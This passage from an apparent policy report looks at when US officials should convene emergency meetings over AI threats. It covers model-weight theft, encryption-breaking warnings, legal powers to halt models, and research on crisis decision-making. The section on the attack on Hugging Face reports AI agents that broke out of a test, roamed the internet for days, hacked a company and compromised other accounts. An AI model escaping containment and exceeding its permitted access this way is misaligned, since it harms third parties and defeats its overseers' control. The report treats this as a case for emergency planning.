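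| Situation | *C* | *D* | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | $2 million | $500 million | 0.4% |
| Earlier false alarms have worn out the principals | $50 million | $500 million | 10% |
| Waiting until tomorrow would lose only a little | $2 million | $20 million | 10% |
| A prompt decision might prevent a pandemic | $2 million | $1 trillion | 0.0002% |

The last row has the opposite problem, because anyone who can describe a big enough disaster can demand a meeting on almost no evidence. No intelligence analyst can tell a 0.0002 percent chance from zero. The formula is a useful reminder that officials should not wait until they are sure, but they need another way to choose which of many unlikely warnings to escalate.

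### A five-part test

A convener could ask five questions, all of which a well-briefed official should be able to answer roughly in ten minutes:

- **Severity:** Could this kill many people, knock out essential services over a wide area, or give a hostile government a large military advantage?
- **Time left:** Would waiting a day or two lose much of the chance to limit the harm?
- **Several agencies:** Does the response need departments that do not answer to one another?
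- **Principals' powers:** Does it need a decision that only a cabinet secretary or the President can make?
- **Irreversibility:** If the warning is true and officials do nothing, could they repair the damage later?

An AI threat should have to be both severe and urgent to justify an emergency session. A severe threat that is three years away belongs on the agenda of an ordinary meeting, and an agency should handle an urgent but minor one. If one department has all the powers needed to address a severe and urgent threat, it should simply act, as Bessent did when he warned the banks about Mythos.

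The deputies should meet if the response needs several agencies. If it also needs the principals' powers, the principals should meet too, preferably after the deputies have spent an hour checking the facts. Officials need less certainty when the damage would be irreversible. They might reasonably want better than even odds of damage they could repair within a month before they convene the principals, but a one-in-ten chance of permanent damage might be enough.

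Officials can use these questions to estimate *D*. Severity limits how large it can be. The next three questions are about how much of it would disappear if officials waited or left the matter to someone more junior. The exact percentages matter less than whether the four conveners have roughly agreed on them beforehand.

### A hypothetical theft

Suppose an American developer discovers that someone has been copying the weights of its best unreleased model out of a data center in small pieces. The company can't tell whether the copy is complete. The National Security Agency (NSA) has separately intercepted a message that seems to link a foreign intelligence service to the theft. Officials estimate a 30 percent chance that this service has a working copy or soon will.

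With the values above, a session would be worth 0.3 × $500 million, or $150 million, which is 75 times its cost. Even if the chance were only 2 percent, the session would be worth five times its cost. The formula would therefore justify a session about nearly anything.

The severity of a model theft depends on which model is stolen. Mahmood points out that a thief can easily train away a stolen model's safeguards and use it as a weapon immediately. But he also estimates that models anyone can download catch up with the best ones in about three months on average. If that holds, the thief gains a lead of only months, and the theft of the newest model would do most of its damage in the first weeks. The theft of last year's model would hardly justify an emergency session.

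The theft easily passes the time test because the thief may still be copying parts of the model and may not have started to use it. If the company had instead found that the copying ended two months ago, the theft would be just as serious, but the deputies could meet on Thursday with better information.

The theft also passes the other tests. The FBI, the NSA, the State Department and the company would have to work together. Only the President and a few Cabinet secretaries could decide to threaten the foreign government or attack the computers that hold the copy. Officials could not undo a completed theft. So the deputies should meet that night and the principals a few hours later, without waiting for proof.

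The theft is invented but quite plausible. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on reviews of the security at OpenAI and Anthropic, which Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarizes. The reviews used a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Both companies were at or just below level 3, which is enough to keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers who work for a government. (Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both of them below level 3.)

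Anthropic disputed the reviews because RAND had not seen its internal systems. But the company's own admission in its August risk report is more convincing than an outsider's rating. The company had described government hackers who use previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no leading developer could stop them.

Foreign companies can also copy a model more slowly through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA called China's tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". The agencies accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA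 Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The total loss may be as large as from a theft of weights, but a large distillation campaign takes so many questions that no single evening decides the outcome. It therefore fails the time test, and a Policy Coordination Committee could handle it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI called an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Two agents did the hacking, one running on a model OpenAI had not yet released. According to Hugging Face's analysis, they had been loose on the internet for more than four days before the attack (Washington Examiner, *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*). Between 9 and 13 July they carried out more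 than 17,600 hacking actions, at least two a minute on average.

If the White House had known about this intrusion on 9 July, it would have had difficulty judging the severity. Many developers download models from Hugging Face, so an intruder who tampered with those files could have spread the damage widely. Time was short, and the FBI, CISA and the NSA could all have contributed. But the response did not need the principals' powers, because OpenAI could switch off its own agents. The event justified an urgent meeting of the Cyber Response Group and perhaps of the deputies, especially while nobody knew who the attacker was.

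An emergency session would have been pointless by the time of the announcement. Hugging Face had already detected and disrupted the intrusion when OpenAI contacted it, according to a letter from the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

There was a good case for a routine deputies' meeting, though. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had also compromised accounts on other platforms. A day later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) described much about the incident as still a mystery. If someone senior had asked what else the company's agents had been doing, Australia might have heard about the Medicare breach several weeks earlier.

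### The encryption warnings

The second case is closer to a jump in capability. Encryption protects bank accounts, messages and state secrets with mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. Starting in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and Commerce's testing center that their models were making much faster progress on these problems than anyone had expected. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

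On Monday 30 November, Anthropic said publicly that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on two standards for post-quantum encryption, the new kind meant to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers replied that the method needed even more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

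On Wednesday the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed privately. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. On Saturday OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards.

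Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. An official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay that "people don't need to hoard food" (*The world is not ending*, 2026).

This threat easily passes the severity test. It also involves many agencies, and some decisions must be made at the highest level. In June, for instance, Trump gave agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption, and only he could bring that date forward for the whole government. Some of the damage is irreversible, because adversaries are already storing encrypted data, hoping to read it later. But for most of the summer and fall, a week's delay would have changed very little. The principals should have discussed the subject at an ordinary meeting in the summer, with time to prepare, and perhaps they did.

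An emergency meeting of the deputies around 30 November would have had the narrower purpose of agreeing on one statement. Three federal offices and eight large companies were about to speak on a subject that could start a panic, and even security experts struggled to work out how serious the danger was. An hour's meeting might well have prevented some of the confusion. The Super Intelligence Force may have done some of this work. It has senior members, including Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. It met executives from six technology companies on 3 December, but to discuss deadlines for AI safety, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

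Officials could also have used the quiet months to agree on a trigger for an emergency meeting, which is much easier to do in advance than on the night a report arrives. If a company reported a *practical* attack on encryption that banks use today, the time test would be met, and the principals should gather within hours.

### False alarms, leaks and political misuse

The chair should demand much stronger evidence for acting against another country than for holding a meeting. Skeptics can fairly say that most AI warnings will turn out to be wrong or exaggerated, and Sabin noted that rumors about AI and encryption had proved overblown before the NSA spoke up. But a mistaken meeting does much less harm than a mistaken decision. In the Solar Sunrise case, officials lost little by suspecting Iraq for three weeks, while attacking Iraq in the first week would have been a disaster. More than half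 of the practitioners in the 2026 survey thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, so a hasty accusation would be dangerous.

Repeated false alarms are harder to deal with, because people learn not to come to emergency sessions. A preliminary call among the deputies would filter out many of them. Keeping a record of how often each kind of warning proved true would also help. The Air Force could do this for its 112 radiation alerts, but nobody has that many AI alerts to count yet.

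Leaks are a more serious problem for AI than for most subjects. A thief who learned that the government had noticed the theft would hurry. If word got out about a mathematical weakness in encryption, other countries would know where to look, and anyone who had been at the meeting could make a large profit by selling bitcoin before the news became public.

The encryption case is mildly reassuring here, because the companies and the administration kept the secret for months. The group was fairly small, though, and the secrecy meant that the banks and other businesses that would have to replace their encryption lost those months of preparation. A convener can start with a few people, but should decide at the first meeting when to tell those who have to fix the problem.

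The best-supported objection is political misuse. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Observers largely took this as a response to the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. If the White House announced an emergency over an Anthropic model, many people would wonder whether the danger was real or the company was being punished.

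Officials already use some of their influence out of public view. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in what resembles "a secret regulatory regime", and that it asked companies to pause their work on code-breaking. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has disputed the reports of a pause. The two accounts may not conflict entirely, since VandeHei attributes the request to the administration rather than the NSA. VandeHei approves of the government's caution in this case, but a company that had to withdraw a model under a secret system would have trouble proving that officials had treated it unfairly.

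An emergency session gives nobody new legal powers, which limits what a President could gain by calling one without a real threat. A President who wanted to punish a company could do it without a meeting, where a few secretaries might object and get in the way. It would be easier for an administration close to the AI industry to abuse the process by declining to meet about a real danger, and outsiders would never know. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with Trump in September would not prevent this, because it deals with the conduct of companies rather than officials. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

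A written test would help prevent both abuses. The convener could record a one-line answer to each of the five questions, whether or not a meeting followed, and the congressional intelligence committees could read the answers later. The White House could publish the questions but keep any numerical thresholds secret, since a foreign intelligence service that knew them would try to stay just below them.

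## What the committees could order in an AI emergency

If the Principals Committee agreed that an American company must shut down one of its AI models, the decision would not bind the company, because the council and its committees only advise and coordinate. Even a unanimous vote under NSPM-1 would only settle what the administration wants. The President, a department head or a judge would then have to sign an order to compel the company.

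A meeting can still help, because these powers are spread across the government and one department may not know what another can do. The table lists the main powers.

| Tool | Legal basis | Who uses it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic sanctions | International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 1977 | The President, then the Treasury | Same day |
| Operations abroad | Military and covert action laws | The President, the Defense Secretary and the CIA | Minutes if prepared, otherwise months |
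| Production orders | Defense Production Act, 1950 | The President and several departments | Days |
| Search warrants | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 1986, and court rules | The FBI, with a judge's approval | Hours |
| Closing communications | Communications Act, 1934, section 706 | The President | Same day |
| Export-control letter | Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | The Commerce Department | Hours |
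| Supply-chain exclusion | 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713 | The Defense Secretary or another agency head | About a week in 2026 |
| Request to a company | None needed | Any official | Minutes |

Congress passed all these laws before frontier models existed, and every one of them has gaps when officials apply it to AI.

### Threats from abroad

If a foreign group had stolen a model, the President could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which applies once the President declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury can then freeze the group's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with the group. That would cut off a thief who was renting American computers to run the stolen model. Obama declared an emergency over malicious hacking in 2015 and his successors have renewed it, so the Treasury could add the thief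 to its sanctions list the same day.

The act is a poor way to stop an American company's model, because it requires a foreign interest in the property. The government's lawyers might find such an interest. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Treasury froze the assets of American charities that it linked to terrorists abroad. But Congress exempted "informational materials" from the act, and in 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok partly because of that exemption. An AI developer would surely argue that the exemption also covers a model's answers.

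With the President's approval, hackers from the military or the CIA could try to delete a stolen model or disable the computers it runs on. For a covert operation, the President must sign a written finding and report it to Congress, though in an emergency the President can sign it up to 48 hours after approving the operation. The operation may take minutes if the hackers are already inside the right network, but they can't be sure of destroying every copy, and a foreign government whose computers they attack may retaliate. Federal law keeps the CIA out of domestic policing and restricts what soldiers can do inside the United States, so neither the CIA nor the military could easily shut down an American data center.

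### Older laws and American companies

The Defense Production Act gives the President strong powers over American companies, but mostly to make them produce things. Officials can make a company fill government orders before its other orders, and can allocate materials, services and facilities to national defense. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its models without restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Lawfare, a legal publication, noted that he had apparently dropped the idea by that Friday.

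A bold lawyer might argue that the Defense Production Act lets the President "allocate" a developer's data centers to other work, leaving a dangerous model with no computers to run on. Judges might well reject that argument, because the act is meant for getting goods delivered, not for stopping a business. The act's power to demand information is probably more useful. Biden relied on it in 2023 when he ordered developers to report on their largest training runs, and a President could use it again to find out what a model had been doing. Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it every few years.

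The FBI can act quickly when it suspects that someone has broken into computers, which is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A judge can approve a warrant by telephone, and agents can then search or seize a company's servers. They can sometimes also access other people's computers remotely. In 2021 the FBI used a warrant to delete hackers' code from hundreds of American email servers without asking the owners first. The FBI might remove copies of a rogue AI in the same way, if it could find them all.

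But a warrant requires evidence of a crime, and the act punishes deliberate conduct. A company whose agent escaped from a test by accident may not have committed a crime, and one whose model had only been good at designing viruses would not have broken any law on computer intrusion.

Section 706 of the Communications Act might let the President shut down data centers. Weeks after Pearl Harbor, Congress extended it from radio to wire communications. If the President proclaims a war or a threat of war, he can close any "facility or station for wire communication". That could include data centers, because the legal definition of wire communication covers the equipment and services that go with it. A narrower reading would exclude a data center running a model because it is computing rather than communicating, much like a factory with a telephone.

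No President is known to have used section 706 to close part of the internet, so the courts have not had to choose between these readings. Few AI accidents would amount to a threat of war anyway. If the narrow reading is right, the President could close only the cables, which would cut the model off from the outside but leave it running inside the building.

### The export order of 12 June 2026

Export controls were the fastest tool in 2026. At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from other users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. AP's *Anthropic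 says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models.

Early reports differed on who had given the order. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, attributed it to the White House. But a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, also traced it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. So the administration used Commerce's export powers to limit foreign nationals' access. Trump or his aides may have approved the letter beforehand.

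Lawyers call this kind of order an "is-informed" letter, because Commerce privately informs a company that it needs a license for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Commerce can issue the letters so quickly because they need no public notice.

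The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A Commerce regulation lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave concern about that risk some factual basis.

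The firm was more doubtful about the law. It knew of no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreigner in the world, and it questioned whether letting people use a model over the internet is an export at all. Commerce had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce a power over remote access that the bill's sponsors presumably thought it lacked.

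Anthropic also disputed the facts. It said the government had shown it only a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an interest in saying so, but the government did not publish its evidence. In a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had skipped a notice process required by the 2018 act (Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether anyone had first invited Anthropic to pause the models voluntarily, and who would decide when the order should end. The principals would do well to settle who decides when an order ends before they adjourn.

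An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the limits on Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The order had lasted 18 days. Its withdrawal may have left the court with little to decide in the customer's lawsuit.

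The letter led Anthropic to shut the models down only because the company had no quick way to check its users' nationality. A company that could check might obey a similar letter and still serve Americans. It could also keep running the model in its own offices with American staff. An export order would therefore do little about a model misbehaving inside its developer's systems. Such an order is also hard to reconcile with Trump's own policy, since ten days before the letter he had specified that Executive Order 14409 did not authorize compulsory licensing.

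### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The government can at least stop using a model. After Trump's order of 27 February against Anthropic's products, several agencies cut off access within hours, though he gave the Pentagon six months to do so. In an emergency, officials would have to cut off access themselves. The California court found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down copies of Claude once they are running on Pentagon systems.

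A supply-chain designation goes further by shutting a company out of government work. This power has been tested in court in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Amodei refused to drop his limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hegseth then announced on social media that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. Formal letters followed on 4 March under two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts.

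In California, Judge Rita Lin considered the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems when an "adversary" might sabotage them. The Secretary must first consult the relevant officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and notify Congress.

Lin ruled against the Pentagon on 27 August. She found that Hegseth had no power to order contractors to boycott Anthropic, that the government had punished the company for its speech in violation of the First Amendment, and that it had denied the company due process. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary. He wrote it three days after Hegseth's announcement and called Anthropic "hostile" in it. Two days later, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close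 here."

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It was considering the other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, which covers dangers from any person, not only an adversary, and lets an agency head act before giving notice if the matter is urgent. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work.

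Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Those cases give some support to the prediction, but three is a small number.

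The Pentagon does have a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty would be a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but it is a weaker reason to call the company a potential saboteur. Michael's email is also hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

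A designation would not stop a dangerous model, since the company could keep running it for everyone else. The February dispute may also have made emergencies harder to handle, because companies may now hesitate to report problems through the early warning system that Michael is building.

### Asking a company to stop

The government can make a request with one phone call, and a developer that has lost control of its agent will probably want help. Even companies with no emergency sometimes agree to government requests. According to Mayer Brown, an unnamed developer said on 26 June that it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to.

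But a company can refuse. Before the June order, the administration had tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing its model, according to an Axios report relayed by 9to5Mac. Companies are most likely to refuse when they disagree with officials about how dangerous a model is, which is also when officials most need a legal power to fall back on.

### Can the government halt an American model?

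No federal statute clearly allows an official to order an American company to stop running a model inside the United States. A President determined to give such an order would probably rely on a broad reading of the laws above and a claim of constitutional power to protect the country.

The leading precedent is discouraging for such a President. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. A district judge ruled against him within three weeks, and in June the Supreme Court agreed, by six votes to three, that he had no such power. But Truman had other ways to deal with a strike, and the mills themselves posed no danger. Judges might be more lenient if an AI model were breaking into hospital computer systems when the President acted.

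The Anthropic litigation offers some support for that guess. In April 2026 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it heard the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. But the California court took only weeks to block the designation it was reviewing, and Lin later noted that the government had shown no specific security risk that the designation would avert.

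In practice the government could probably stop a model for a few days, which would be enough in many emergencies. Few executives would defy a signed order during an emergency, and a court would need time to hear the case. A company that believed the order was mistaken or a punishment would be harder to stop, because it would have respectable legal grounds to resist. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

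### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would create a government power to block dangerous advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes them. Each would also set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and establish evaluations of advanced models. None would override stronger state laws.

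Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the lightest of these bills and would set no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version was before the House in July as H.R. 9925, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under that rule, officials could have settled their doubts about Fable before its public release. But approval at release comes too late for a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

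The SAFE AI Act deals best with that earlier stage, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could alert Washington the day something went wrong, whereas Australia waited months to hear about its Medicare portal. The act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, and would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It appears to be the plan announced on 19 November in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

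None of the three bills had become law by 4 December 2026. Congress has been slow even with bills that have made more progress. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if the next Congress passed it in its first month, they would not begin until the summer of 2028.

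## What studies and exercises show about deciding fast

Until Congress passes one of these bills, officials in an AI emergency will have to choose among older powers, perhaps within hours. Studies, mostly of foreign policy crises, provide fairly good evidence that groups that follow careful procedures tend to get better results. Government agencies and research institutes have also begun to rehearse AI emergencies, but there is much less evidence that rehearsal helps.

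### Nineteen presidential crises

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined how Presidents and their advisers handled 19 crises. Irving Janis, a psychologist, popularized the word "groupthink" for what happens when members of a close group want agreement so badly that they stop examining the alternatives. The crises ran from 1947 to 1973, according to Esser's review of groupthink research, *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998).

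The researchers scored each crisis for seven symptoms of poor decision making that Janis and his colleague Leon Mann had described in 1977. The table gives each symptom as *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) lists it, with an invented example from a meeting about a stolen AI model.

| Symptom | Example |
|---|---|
| Too few alternatives | Officials compare sanctions with a cyberattack, but nobody suggests asking the country that hosts the servers to switch them off |
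| Too few objectives | They try to recover the model and forget to protect the hospitals it might attack |
| No second look at the preferred choice | Nobody asks what happens if the cyberattack misses a copy |
| No second look at rejected choices | New evidence makes sanctions more promising, but the group has moved on |
| Poor search for information | Nobody phones the company's engineers |
| Bias in handling information | Officials believe the reports that point to China and doubt the rest |
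| No contingency plan | The cyberattack fails, and they have to start again |

Outside experts then rated how each crisis had affected vital American interests and the level of international conflict. Using separate raters was a good precaution, because people who have just read about a badly run meeting tend to judge its outcome as bad too. Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse on both measures.

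The result could still be misleading. In an easy crisis, a President may have time to consult widely, and things may turn out well whatever the President does. Historians may also look harder for mistakes in meetings that led to disasters, and the researchers relied on other people's accounts of those meetings.

Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, answer the first worry well. They studied 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 and asked 21 foreign policy experts to rate the outcomes. The group's structure and its handling of information both affected the outcome, but the situation it faced made very little difference. However, they also scored the process from case studies, so the second worry remains.

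A later study, *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (Keller, Yang and James, 2022), used a larger set of cases but measured a different outcome, the severity of violence. It covered every American case in an international database of crises. The way a President organized advisers affected how severe the violence was, even after allowing for the balance of power and the setting of the conflict. This is only indirect evidence about good decisions, because a President can use a great deal of force and succeed.

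### David Welch's objection

A later dispute over the study centered on the best-documented of its 19 crises, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. David Welch, then at Harvard, argued in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (1989) that new evidence had shown the study's sources on the crisis to be incomplete. He also questioned the study's conclusions and its criteria for a good process. Herek, Janis and Huth, who had conducted the original study, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989).

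Rescoring one of the 19 crises would probably not reverse the overall pattern. But if the sources were inadequate for the best-documented crisis, they were probably worse for most of the others. Welch's doubts about the criteria are harder to settle, because new documents can't show how much weight a contingency plan deserves compared with a thorough search for alternatives.

More broadly, Aldag and Fuller think the theory of groupthink became popular based on a small and rather special set of cases, and that later research has not consistently supported it. This is a good reason to be wary of the theory's claims about why groups go wrong. A chair can use the seven symptoms as a checklist without accepting those claims.

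Janis's claim that close-knit groups are especially prone to groupthink is one of the weaker parts of his theory. Esser describes a 1992 reanalysis of ten historical cases by Philip Tetlock and others, who found that faulty organization and procedures strongly predicted groupthink, while closeness hardly did. If they are right, it does little harm that Trump's senior officials get along, and a lack of regular procedure would be a bigger concern.

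### How Kennedy's group changed its mind

On the morning of 16 October 1962, John F. Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He secretly taped many of the meetings that followed. Near the end of the first meeting, he said the United States was certainly going to take out the missiles. Most of that day's discussion was about how large an air strike should be.

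Over the next few days, the advisers found problems with the air strike. The Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile. A strike would kill Soviet soldiers, and Moscow might retaliate against West Berlin. George Ball of the State Department and Robert Kennedy, the Attorney General, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. The alternatives ranged from a partial blockade, which would stop only ships carrying military supplies, to a full invasion. The New York Review of Books reports that President Kennedy settled on the partial blockade on 20 October, although by his own account he made his final decision a day later.

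If President Kennedy had needed to decide on the evening of 16 October 1962, he would probably have ordered an air strike. Nobody can know whether the strike would have led to nuclear war, but the danger was greater than his advisers realized. The Soviet Union had about 40,000 troops in Cuba, roughly four times the CIA's estimate, and short-range nuclear weapons that the Americans did not know about.

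The psychologist Clark McCauley is less impressed by the group's performance. According to Esser's summary, McCauley believes Kennedy's advisers made two decisions. They quickly agreed that the missiles called for a tough military response, a choice he thinks groupthink affected, and then thought carefully about which military response to use. With a deadline of a few hours, they would still have made the hasty first decision but would not have had time to think carefully about the second.

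*The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a 2026 conference paper, goes further and argues that faulty premises guided the group throughout. But the group eventually reconsidered a diplomatic option it had rejected. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had suggested giving up American missiles in Turkey as part of a settlement, and several colleagues attacked the idea. A week later Kennedy secretly promised to remove the missiles, which helped end the crisis.

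Dobbs notes in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* that some scholars think the crisis offers little guidance for policymakers today. The timetable gives their view some support. Kennedy could keep the matter secret for almost a week, and he believed he had a few days before all the missiles were ready to fire. OpenAI's agents carried out their whole attack on Hugging Face in about the same length of time.

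Kennedy's choice of a blockade is a more useful guide, because it let him order an air strike later, when a strike could not have been undone. Officials with two hours to respond to an AI emergency could look for a similar first step. If thieves were running a stolen model on rented American servers, the government could get the servers disconnected that night and wait for better evidence before attacking computers abroad.

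### What a deadline does to a group

Even the impression of being short of time can make people think less carefully. *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Renshon and Renshon, 2008) describes an experiment in which Leon Mann and Charlotte Tan gave two groups the same amount of time for a task, but told one group that it would have to hurry because 25 minutes wasn't long. That group came up with fewer alternatives and thought less about the consequences. In another experiment, people threatened with an electric shock tended to answer before considering all the options.

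These were laboratory tasks, and cabinet secretaries have much more practice at working under pressure. Renshon and Renshon also note that people react to stress differently and that extra time does not guarantee good judgment. Still, a chair can easily apply the first finding by telling the group the actual deadline for its decision.

A chair can also make sure that the person who knows the answer gets to speak. *Tell It Like It Is* (Kelman, Sanders and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1952 experiment with groups in which only one member had the right answer. When the leader encouraged everyone to give an opinion, 76 percent of the groups got it right, compared with 36 percent when the leader was inactive. A separate study found that Navy crews were less likely to accept a correct answer from someone of low rank.

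In an AI emergency, the person with the right answer might be a young engineer on a video link, listening to a dozen of the most powerful people in the country. The chair should call on the engineer by name, preferably before any cabinet secretary gives a view. This matters even more in a restricted group, which may have only one technical expert.

Kelman and colleagues interviewed 20 heads of federal organizations, ten whom experts had nominated as outstanding and ten picked at random. Both groups seemed to consult about equally carefully, but the outstanding executives valued decisiveness more. The researchers suggest that "paralysis by analysis" may be at least as great a danger in government as groupthink.

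None of the 20 worked in foreign policy, and they were describing their own behavior, which people tend to make sound better than it was. But the warning seems fair, because a nervous official could use Janis's list to justify another round of questions while an AI system was shutting down power stations.

### Rehearsals for an AI emergency

Kennedy's team had learned some of its caution from the failed Bay of Pigs invasion 18 months earlier. Beckner (2012), in *Decision-Making during National Security Crisis*, concludes that largely the same people decided badly over the Bay of Pigs, better in the Cuban missile crisis, and badly again over Vietnam. A tabletop exercise, in which people talk through their response to an invented crisis, lets them learn from mistakes without the consequences of a real one.

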